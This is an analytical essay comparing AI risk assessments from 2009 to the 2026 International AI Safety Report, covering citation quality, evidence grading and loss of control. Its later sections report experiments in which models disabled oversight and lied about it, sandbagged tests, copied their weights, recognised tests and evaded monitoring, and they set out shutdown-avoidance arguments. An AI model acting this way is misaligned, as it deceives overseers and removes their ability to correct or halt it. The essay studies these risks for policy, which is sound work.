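| Starred | 23 (27%) | 12 (14%) |
| Preprints | 35 (41%) | 21 (24%) |
| Starred, preprint or both | 43 (50%) | 24 (28%) |

Half the references in the capabilities block are starred, preprints or both, compared with just over a quarter in the other block. The preprint figures include company reports hosted on a preprint server, and some of the papers may have passed peer review elsewhere. The difference in subject probably explains most of the gap, but some of it may arise because the samples come from different editions. Companies build the leading models and publish a lot of the research on what those models can do. Research on privacy has a longer academic history, and the second block includes peer-reviewed work from as far back as 2006.

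Eight of the 23 starred entries in the capabilities block are company web pages, mostly about deals between AI developers and the large firms that supply their computing power. Nobody would expect these pages to be peer reviewed, and without them, at most 15 of the starred entries are research papers.

The capabilities evidence is still worth treating with care because a large share of it comes from the companies, which have an obvious reason to present their models as impressive. Much of the argument about future risks starts from how capable the systems are and how fast they are improving.

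### Following a claim back to its source

The interim report's explanation of how developers train general-purpose AI includes the claim that training a leading model takes roughly ten billion times as much computation as it did in 2010. The source is reference 17, "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning", a 2022 conference paper by Jaime Sevilla and five co-authors. A reader can find the paper in about a minute, whereas claims in the 2009 report are much harder to trace to a source.

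However, the claim is about 2024, and a 2022 paper cannot include models from the next two years. The writers must have extended its trend or used newer figures. Their reference list includes a 2024 database from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, but they do not cite it for this sentence. The figure of ten billion may well be right, but the cited paper can support only part of it.

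The sentence just before that one has a worse problem. It gives the number of chips used to train two language models, Falcon-180B and Google's PaLM, but cites only a paper about PaLM-E, a different model that the same section of the report lists under robotics. The writers probably meant to cite the PaLM paper. The reference list also includes a paper on the Falcon models, but the sentence doesn't cite it.

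The January 2025 edition has similar slips. The entry for OpenAI's 2023 safety document on the model GPT-4V links to the document for a later model, GPT-4o. The list of acronyms expands GPQA, the name of a difficult science test, as "Grade School Quality Assessment", but the original paper, which is in the interim list, describes the test as "graduate-level".

None of these errors changes a conclusion, and some mistakes are inevitable with more than a thousand references. Outsiders can find and report such errors. Bengio's team seems to have known that the citations needed more checking, since it thanks José Luis León Medina in the 2026 edition for help with citation quality control and formatting.

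### The missing search protocol

References show which sources the writers used, but not which ones they missed or rejected. Researchers in medicine often address this with a systematic review. Before they search, they write a protocol that lists the databases, the search terms and the criteria for accepting studies. Then they report how many studies they found and why they excluded some. Other people can repeat the search and check whether they get the same result.

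Neither the interim report nor the January 2025 edition sets out a protocol of this kind. The writers published their six indicators of quality, but no search terms or list of rejected sources. A reader can check the papers cited for a claim but cannot tell whether the writers also found papers against it, or never looked for any.

The writers were also sometimes judging their own work. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on computation, was in the writing group for the interim report. He and Anson Ho, another co-author, were in the group for the January 2025 edition, which cites the paper again. This is hard to avoid when the writers are experts, and it would be silly to leave out a relevant paper because a contributor wrote it. But the asterisk covers only companies, so readers have to compare names themselves to find these cases. A second symbol for contributors' own work would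 be easy to add.

The interim list gives some evidence that the writers looked at both sides of disputes. It includes a 2022 paper on "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly once a language model is large enough, followed by a 2023 paper with a title questioning whether these abilities are "a Mirage". But the dispute is well known, and anyone working on language models would have come across both papers. A protocol would help more with obscure work, such as studies in languages other than English or from fields that AI researchers rarely read.

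The best argument for not doing a systematic review is that it would have been impractical. Systematic reviews work well for narrow questions with a settled literature, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The January 2025 edition covers topics from cyberattacks to copyright, and its writers had only months to produce it. Some of their most important evidence was on company websites, which academic databases generally do not cover. The IPCC does not base most of its findings on systematic reviews either. The outside reviewers may also notice if an important paper is missing.

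This seems a good enough reason not to attempt a systematic review of every subject, but a weaker reason not to publish a short account of how each chapter's writers searched for sources. They could also commission full systematic reviews of a few narrow, disputed questions, such as how much AI helps a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

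## How the strength of evidence was expressed

References let readers trace a claim to its source, but they don't show how far to rely on it. For that, readers need to know how good the evidence is, how far experts agree, and how probable the outcome is. These three are easy to confuse. With a fair coin, the evidence is excellent and everyone agrees, yet the probability of heads is only 50%. Experts can also all agree that something is very unlikely based on little more than a shared hunch.

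### The IPCC's two scales

Climate scientists have dealt with this problem with calibrated language, a set of fixed words for confidence or probability that each have a published meaning. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales.

The first scale is for confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this, so two teams could choose different levels for the same pair of ratings, although better evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence.

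The second scale is for likelihood, and its terms stand for ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, and authors who can justify a narrower range, such as 90–95%, should give it instead.

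Confidence is distinct from probability, so an author can have high confidence that an event has a 10% chance of happening. Authors should normally have high or very high confidence before they use a likelihood term. If agreement is low and evidence is limited, they should say so without assigning a level of confidence. They also may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that the probability is unknown.

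Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask for a "traceable account", a passage explaining how the authors judged the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own estimates before the discussion starts. Nothing in the chairs' account suggests that the 2009 panel did this.

### Undefined words, from 2009 to 2025

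Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" among the panelists about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. This roughly describes how much the panelists agreed, but gives almost no information about how likely they thought these outcomes were. A panelist who put the chance at 5% and another who put it at one in a million could both call themselves sceptical, but a government might want to respond very differently to each estimate.

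The Stanford panels also used ordinary words without fixed meanings. The committee asked the 2016 panel how AI was "likely" to affect a city by 2030. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, but the Stanford panelists had no such definition. They also wrote that machines with long-term goals of their own were not likely in the near future, without giving a probability or a number of years. The committee wanted to compare each panel's answers with the next, which is harder without definitions. If two panels both call something likely, readers can't tell whether the estimate rose from 70% to 95%.

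The Asilomar principles of 2017 are a partial exception, because their 90% threshold measured agreement, but not agreement about how likely any particular danger was.

The International AI Safety Report had a more direct link to the IPCC. A UK government press release from February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, said the report's guiding principles were inspired by best practice in initiatives such as the IPCC, and named four: comprehensiveness, objectivity, transparency and scientific assessment. The report did not adopt the IPCC's two scales. The 2024 rules contain no scale for confidence or likelihood, and neither do the passages in the two full editions that explain the report's approach.

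The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* mostly described what experts thought. It reported "broad consensus" that current systems could not cause a loss of control, and "high-level consensus" that people should judge openly released models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what already exists. It also reported that experts disagreed about the pace of future progress. It did not define how many experts make a consensus broad, or whether a high-level consensus is weaker. It explained that in many cases it "does not put forward confident views" because scientists were still forming a consensus on the risks.

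The International AI Safety Report sorted the risks roughly by evidence. It described harms such as scams, biased outputs and privacy violations as well established, and evidence for others, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, as gradually emerging. This two-level scale is helpful, but the second level covers very different kinds of evidence. In experiments on biological attacks, an AI system sometimes planned better than human experts with internet access, while there was no comparable test for loss of control. One company had also raised its own rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium".

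### Grading the 2025 statement on loss of control

The wording of the January 2025 International AI Safety Report left out information that the IPCC method would have included. The report made two main claims about loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It said that experts broadly agreed that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but differed greatly on how likely a loss of control was within the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but worried about how severe it would be.

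Agreement on the first claim is high, and the evidence is probably medium. Tests of OpenAI's o1 model had found only rudimentary versions of some of the relevant capabilities, but researchers lacked accepted benchmarks for many of them and disagreed about how to interpret some results. An IPCC author could reasonably assign high confidence, though a more cautious one might choose medium.

The second claim is about opinions, so an author first has to restate it as a finding about the world, such as "a loss of control will occur within the next several years". Agreement on this is low by the writers' own account. The evidence is also limited. Researchers had mainly studied deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its overseers' aims, in artificial settings. Some mathematical models suggested that capable systems would tend to resist control, but key ones assumed for simplicity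 that all the ways a system might generalise from its training were equally likely. Under the IPCC's rules, the author would write "limited evidence, low agreement" without giving a level of confidence or a probability.

Even this short grade would put the weak evidence next to the disagreement, so readers could see that experts differ partly because they have so little evidence. Readers could also compare the grade for loss of control with the grades for scams or cyberattacks, and with its own grade a year later. Grading the evidence would probably also have exposed some loose wording. The report calls it "unlikely" that AI will develop the necessary capabilities in the next several years unless progress is extremely rapid. On the IPCC scale, "unlikely" could mean any probability up to 33%, which is high for a step towards disaster, and the intended probability may have been much lower.

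The grade would also leave out the division of experts into three groups, since "low agreement" could describe either evenly spread opinions or opposing camps. It would leave out the severity of the outcome, which is the main reason some of those experts take a modest chance seriously. The opposite finding, that no loss of control will occur in the next several years, would get the same grade. An official who sees only "limited evidence" beside the first finding might take it as reassurance.

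As a partial remedy, Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend that when one finding depends on another, each should be graded separately. A loss of control, for example, requires that AI systems develop certain capabilities and then use them against human control. Developers can test for many of these capabilities, so evidence on the first step should improve sooner. The second step depends on how future systems generalise from their training, which researchers understand much less well. Separate grades would show policymakers which step has weaker evidence.

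### Gaps, scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues still did not adopt a grading scale in 2026, but they described uncertainty in more detail. They distinguished risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks where the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also gave some estimates as ranges. For example, one study estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance about threefold each year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold.

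The contributors added passages on evidence gaps for the January 2025 edition, and these are now a regular part of each section on a risk. For loss of control, the gaps include a lack of detailed accounts of how it could happen and the difficulty of deciding at what point a system becomes dangerous enough to require safeguards. For future capabilities, researchers cannot reliably predict when particular skills will appear, and they know little about how far AI could speed up its own development. These passages help readers distinguish a risk that researchers have tested and found to be small from one they have barely studied.

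The writers also included four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD had developed:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on longer tasks, but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
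| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks on computers that would take a person a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, but mostly lag behind at physical ones | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. Leaving them out is honest, given how little anyone knows. A ministry can still check whether a policy would work in each scenario, but it can't tell how much to spend on preparing for the fourth. Some readers will probably assume each scenario has a one-in-four chance, which nobody has claimed, and others will pick the one that suits them.

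The forecasts do include numbers. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also surveys people with good forecasting records, gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and a 50% chance that they would solve 75% by 2030. Leading models had passed both levels by September 2026. One result can't show that a 50% forecast was badly judged, but passing the 2030 level so early suggests that the experts underestimated the pace of progress. This comparison would not have been possible if they had predicted only "major progress".

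The 2026 edition also cites a pilot study of whether AI could greatly speed up AI research. Participants estimated the probability that progress would soon compress the six years of advances from 2018 to 2024 into two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. It is unclear which group this means, but it is presumably the superforecasters, since the experts had started at 20%.

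The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so it is not clear which group deserves more trust. One-year forecasts of AI test results have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were about right on two tests, including FrontierMath, and fairly close on two more. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, they were 20 percentage points too low. These records support taking such forecasts seriously for the next year or so, but they give much weaker support to forecasts about events with no close precedent.

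The number and choice of respondents matter too, but the 2026 report does not give the number beside either set of figures. The institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), shows the usual scale. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The experts included computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy think tank staff, so an "expert" forecast about AI may come from someone who has never built a model.

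A survey like this can separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, which the phrase "experts disagree" does not do. If half the experts are sure of one answer and half are sure of the opposite, the average is the same as if everyone had answered 50%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, so a lot of uncertainty would remain even if the experts settled all their differences.

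Precise numbers can still mislead if the question is confusing. One LEAP question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of three descriptions of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these predicted shares as if they were the probabilities of each outcome. Readers objected, and comments on *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for revising its report.

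The numerical forecasts that Bengio and colleagues used are mainly about capabilities and adoption, but forecasters also estimate harms. In a survey from May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters judged a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Later editions of the report could include such estimates beside the evidence, as long as they also give the exact definition of the event.

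### How much evidence policymakers should wait for

Descriptions of evidence matter partly because politicians use them. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in an article that policies involving strong commitments should address risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of AI in each category, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances.

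Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Their main reason is that the available evidence is not a fair sample. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Subtle biases in a model's word associations are harder to detect than openly hostile statements about a group, and they can survive training that removes the open hostility.

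Past evidence can be a poor guide to unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it does not show that a particular call for evidence is insincere.

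They also criticise the 2024 article more directly. They consider its milestones too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met, and suggest that an existing database of AI risks may already meet the first. They also report that five of its 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose, though it later added a general note that some affiliations were missing. Two of the five, Percy Liang and Gaël Varoquaux, were senior advisers to the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, which lists only their academic affiliations. As with the starred references, such ties do not make the argument wrong.

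The reply by Casper and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register powerful models or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

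This seems broadly right, though they probably underestimate the burden. They call the danger of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with large-scale risks from AI. That is plausible for registration but less so for all 15 measures together, especially for a smaller company. Developers would also write much of the required documentation themselves, so the new evidence would keep some of the existing biases unless outsiders could check it.

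The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors had also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, but the reply objects that they gave regulators no particular role in these. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether governments should require companies to produce evidence before there is strong proof of danger. Bommasani and Stephen Casper both belonged to the writing groups for the January 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2024 article had 17 authors, seven of whom contributed to the 2025 edition. Because the report did not recommend policies, the two sides could describe the evidence together without having to agree on how much of it a government needs.

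### Whether formal grades would help

A shared scale for grading evidence would make the writers more consistent. Without one, "limited evidence" may not mean the same thing in the section on biological weapons as in the section on jobs. Grades would also make changes between editions easier to see, and the writers would have to give reasons for raising or lowering them. A field can start grading before its evidence is strong, since medical researchers routinely grade evidence as weak.

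The case against stating likelihood is stronger than the case against stating confidence. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject attempts to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks) because there are "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Narayanan was a senior adviser to both full editions and Kapoor was in both writing groups, so any proposal to attach a likelihood term to loss of control would have met well-informed opposition within the project.

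Even the IPCC has struggled to use its scales consistently. In its fourth assessment, the three working groups favoured different scales, and the group that covered ways to limit climate change used only the terms for evidence and agreement. The fifth assessment was written with the 2010 guidance but still interpreted the relation between confidence and likelihood in different ways. AI researchers have fewer long data series and less settled methods, so they would probably be less consistent at first. Grades could also go out of date within months, or give opponents of regulation a short official phrase to quote.

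A reasonable compromise would be to use only the IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement, and only for the main findings. Each grade would need a sentence on how severe the outcome could be and another on how experts are divided. Probabilities could come from named outside surveys, with the question and the number of respondents given beside them. This would add little work, because the 2026 report already describes the evidence and its gaps for each risk. The hardest part would be getting its writers to agree on what counts as "limited" evidence.

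## How catastrophic risk was treated

Evidence on catastrophic risk, the possibility of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, is especially hard to grade because there has been no AI catastrophe to study. Scientists have to rely on theory, experiments with existing systems and their own judgement. Every edition of the International AI Safety Report has a section on loss of control, but none establishes how likely it is.

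### Reassurance in 2009

Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on pace and control wanted to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain how AI could improve people's lives, and turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

According to the chairs, hopes of utopia and fears of catastrophe both rested on predictions of radical change, and often on the assumption that people would lose control of the machines they had built. The chairs noted that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on such outcomes and overlooked more ordinary opportunities and problems. This was probably a fair description of public debate in 2009, but a danger can be real even if films exaggerate it.

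The advice to reassure the public is also hard to reconcile with the panel's research suggestions. Some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence. The chairs expected this work to clarify how likely such events were and what risks they carried. But if researchers still needed a better definition of the term, they had a weak basis for telling the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. They could have made the narrower claim that nothing in the AI of 2009 pointed towards one.

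In 2010 a reader who had just learned of the panel complained online that they had yet to find anything it had published to justify its position. The complaint was reasonable, because the chairs had explained very little.

Other parts of the panel's work have aged better. The panelists agreed that researchers should develop methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes. They also discussed malware that could learn and reason. Horvitz and Selman imagined programs that would study a person or an organisation for a long time and then take damaging actions, possibly in secret. The panelists thought it wise to invest in defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

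That warning seems to have been right, since attackers now use AI. The International AI Safety Report also describes a competition in which an AI agent, a system that can plan and act with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

The 2009 panelists were willing to prepare for AI-assisted malware before anyone had seen it, but for an intelligence explosion they asked for little more than better definitions. This may have been because malware already existed and AI would only have to improve it, whereas nobody knew how to build the machines that an intelligence explosion would require.

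### From the research agenda to the second Stanford report

By 2014 Horvitz was treating loss of control as an open question. The plan for the One Hundred Year Study, quoted by Russell and colleagues, asked whether superintelligent systems that did not act as humans wished could threaten humanity, how this might happen, and what research would help.

Russell and colleagues argued for such research without estimating the probability of disaster. They thought few researchers would confidently dismiss the chance that AI would surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future. They said a non-negligible chance justifies a modest investment in research, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

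The argument works largely because the research was cheap. The same argument could not justify an expensive measure, such as halting AI development, without some estimate of how likely the danger was. The comparison with insurance also slightly overstates the value of research, which may produce nothing useful, whereas an insurer has to pay after a fire.

The article also explained why people might lose control of a capable system. A system that chooses the actions that best allow it to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish. It may also have a reason to acquire information and other resources, since these help with many goals. Russell and colleagues proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction or shutdown, and on "containers" for systems that might behave badly in less controlled environments. Horvitz and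 Selman had mostly described loss of control as a popular fear in 2009, whereas the 2015 article gave researchers a specific mechanism to test or refute.

The article quotes the 2009 panel selectively. Russell and colleagues quote its scepticism about an intelligence explosion but replace the words about a singularity and large-scale loss of control with an ellipsis. They also omit the panel's advice to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely. A reader who knew the panel only from this article would probably think it was more worried than it was.

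Three of the 2017 Asilomar principles bear directly on catastrophe. One, on capability caution, advises against "strong assumptions" about the upper limits of future AI. Another calls for planning for and mitigating risks, especially "catastrophic or existential" ones, in proportion to their expected impact. The third calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

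People with very different forecasts could support these principles. Expected impact depends on both the probability of an outcome and its severity, so a sceptic and a pessimist could agree on the rule and still disagree about how much money to spend. The principle on self-improvement covers much the same possibility as the intelligence explosion that the 2009 panelists had doubted. The 2017 participants did not have to decide whether it was likely, only what should happen if someone tried to build a self-improving system.

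The Stanford panels focused on nearer-term issues. In 2016 the panelists found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The 2021 panel's answers to a standing question about the most pressing dangers of AI included disinformation, discrimination in medicine, and the tendency to see AI as a solution to every problem. This focus was sensible for panels asked about cities and people's lives, but neither gave much space to the superintelligence questions in the study's original plan.

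### What loss of control means in the January 2025 edition

In the interim edition of May 2024, Bengio described loss of control as a future in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if it became clear they were causing harm. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* instead described it as a situation in which people had no clear path to regaining control. It defined control as the ability to oversee a system and adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways.

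The 2025 definition does not mention harm, so a loss of control could in principle be harmless. Both editions make this point with computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Some researchers think a severe loss of control could lead to human extinction, just as human control over the environment has threatened other species. But the 2025 edition acknowledges that researchers had described the route from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

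The 2025 edition also distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In a passive scenario, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, because the decisions are too fast or complex to follow or because people trust the systems too much. Competition can make this worse if checking causes a company or government to fall behind its rivals. In an active scenario, a system behaves in ways that undermine control, for example by hiding what it is doing. The section is mostly about active scenarios because researchers have discussed them more, and it lists the limited study of passive ones among the evidence gaps.

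Because of this emphasis, a reader who skims the section could easily conclude that loss of control requires a machine that resists its operators. Assessing passive loss of control requires less speculation about how a future system would behave, and researchers have already studied people who rely too much on automated advice.

### The 2025 argument and its evidence

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists ten capabilities that could help an AI system undermine human control. A system might need to make and carry out long plans, deceive people, evade oversight, infer what people believe, or use information about its own situation. It might also need to persuade people, copy itself, develop other AI systems, attack computer networks, or do research in other fields. Nobody knows which combination would be enough. The answer also depends on safeguards, because a system needs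 more capability to escape better oversight.

A system with these capabilities might never use them against its operators on its own, but someone could tell it to, either out of malice or because they think AI ought to replace humanity. The International AI Safety Report quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession". Evidence about how many people would act on such views was limited, and there was little research on safeguards against them.

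Most discussion instead concerns misalignment, an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. The *International AI Safety Report* describes two ways this can arise during training. One is goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, people had little time to judge an AI system's summaries. The system learned to write summaries that were increasingly convincing but increasingly false, with fake quotations that the judges believed.

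In goal misgeneralisation, the training is correct but the system learns the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, where the coin always appeared in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location.

Neither experiment was dangerous, and the second used a system that could do little besides play the game. The worry is what a similar error could do in a more capable system. A system that could tell when people were watching might learn to behave well only then. The report compares it to a dog that is told off for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only when its owner is home. In January 2025 there was little empirical evidence on how likely AI systems were to do this.

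The mathematical argument is similar to the one Russell and colleagues made in 2015. For most goals, a capable system will do better if nobody can interfere with it. The January 2025 edition uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without any fear of death or wish for power, the robot has a reason to make itself hard to switch off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

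The argument assumes that the system pursues a goal consistently, but researchers do not have a good understanding of what it means for a language model to have goals. The simplified models also leave out how much developers influence what a system learns. The argument is a good reason to study the problem, but it does not show how likely the problem is.

The evidence on whether misalignment will get worse was also mixed. People find it harder to judge AI systems' work as tasks become more complex, and more capable systems seem better at exploiting mistakes in the feedback they receive. But human feedback had greatly reduced some problems, such as offensive outputs, and AI tools could already help people give faster or more accurate feedback.

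### The three positions on likelihood

The interim edition had already divided experts into those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those in between. Bengio wrote that the experts in between saw a "low-likelihood" risk, and the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* changed the phrase to "modest-likelihood". Readers can't tell whether those experts had become more worried or the writers had simply chosen a different word.

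Much of the disagreement stems from different views on whether developers will build sufficiently capable agents in the medium term, and whether researchers and governments will find ways to control them in time. Sceptics can consider the risk remote because they expect slow progress, even if control is a hard problem, or because they trust oversight to keep up with fast progress. A single new result may therefore persuade only some of them.

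The interim edition was particularly careful about expert opinion. Bengio wrote that there was no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control, and that scientists' opinions could not replace research. He mentioned a statement in which several hundred AI researchers said the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but added that it did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The January 2025 edition says that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign. That is probably true of many of them, but the interim edition's wording was closer to the statement's text.

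### Changes in the 2026 section

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added a third condition for a loss of control. In addition to the system having the capabilities and using them, people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to cause harm. That opportunity depends mostly on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that can create new cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

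This addition is useful because governments and companies can limit access and permissions now. They can decide whether an AI agent should be able to move money or change a power grid's settings without first settling whether future systems will be misaligned.

| | Interim edition, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control means | Society can't meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | Systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
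| Existing systems | No significant risk, because their capabilities are limited | Capabilities too weak for any meaningful risk of active loss of control | Early signs of relevant capabilities, but not at the level required |
| Experts' views of likelihood | Implausible, likely, or low but worth attention | Implausible, likely, or modest but worth attention | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |

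The 2026 edition reports only two positions on how likely a loss of control is. One of them now combines people who expect it with people who give it a small chance but worry about the consequences. This grouping is tidier but less informative, since the two groups might support very different policies. Bengio and colleagues give more detail on the sceptics, however. Some argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others that monitoring will detect and prevent dangerous behaviour.

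There was also more experimental evidence by 2026. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower on ability tests after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to a new server.

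These experiments are better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do. An instruction to succeed at all costs encourages extreme behaviour, so the first experiment is weak evidence of how a model would behave when given an ordinary task. Bengio and colleagues also note that models showing such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or were caught. Agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. However, the length of the tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

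The reliability of safety tests may be the most serious concern for policymakers. By February 2026 models had become better at recognising when they were being tested and at finding loopholes that earned high scores. Attempts to penalise this behaviour sometimes produced models that evaded the monitoring. If a model behaves differently in a test than in use, a good result is weaker evidence that it is safe to release.

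Bengio and colleagues nevertheless wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That statement is less reassuring about how agents behave outside the laboratory now that AI agents have taken unauthorised actions, as they did in the summer of 2026. However, unauthorised actions are not the same as a loss of control that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse.

### The evidence dilemma

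In the interim edition's conclusion, Bengio appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of certainty is not a good reason to put off dealing with a serious threat. He used it to argue for building consensus and for spending on understanding and addressing the risks. The two full editions instead describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, which gives more weight to the costs of acting too early. It rests on four premises:

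1. General-purpose AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly.
2. Evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess.
3. Measures based on thin evidence may be ineffective, unnecessary or even harmful.
4. Waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to prevent the harm.

If all four are true, neither acting early nor waiting is safe in general. Which is better in a particular case depends on how bad the harm would be, whether people could reverse it, and how much the proposed measure would cost.

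The premise that AI is progressing rapidly has good support. In his note on OpenAI's o3 model in the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he had until recently thought was out of reach. Nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects in the real world, which supports the premise that evidence about risks arrives later than the capabilities.

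Acting early also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues point out that keeping AI out of critical settings may reduce its benefits, and they warn that governments could entrench ineffective measures. Such measures can also give people false confidence, and officials may be reluctant to repeal them once companies have paid to comply.

Waiting is much more dangerous for some risks than for others. If a new kind of scam appears, a government can study it, change the law and limit further losses. With loss of control, it may not get a second chance, because the term is defined to mean that people have no clear way to regain control. The case for early action is therefore much stronger for loss of control than for most other harms, if the risk is real.

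How long preparation would take also matters. In 2024, Bengio called it unclear whether solving the technical problems would take many years. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says more firmly that substantial advance work will be necessary if the risk is substantial. It adds that waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time, at least if progress is extremely rapid and many systems only appear to share their overseers' aims. Both conditions are uncertain, so someone who doubts either has a reasonable case for waiting longer.

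The 2025 edition describes two ways to make the dilemma less severe. Early warning systems would trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and rules could require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Stephen Casper and his co-authors also argued that year for rules that produce evidence, such as mandatory incident reports. But warning systems and proofs of safety rely heavily on tests, so they work less well if models can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

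### Whether the dilemma lets in speculation

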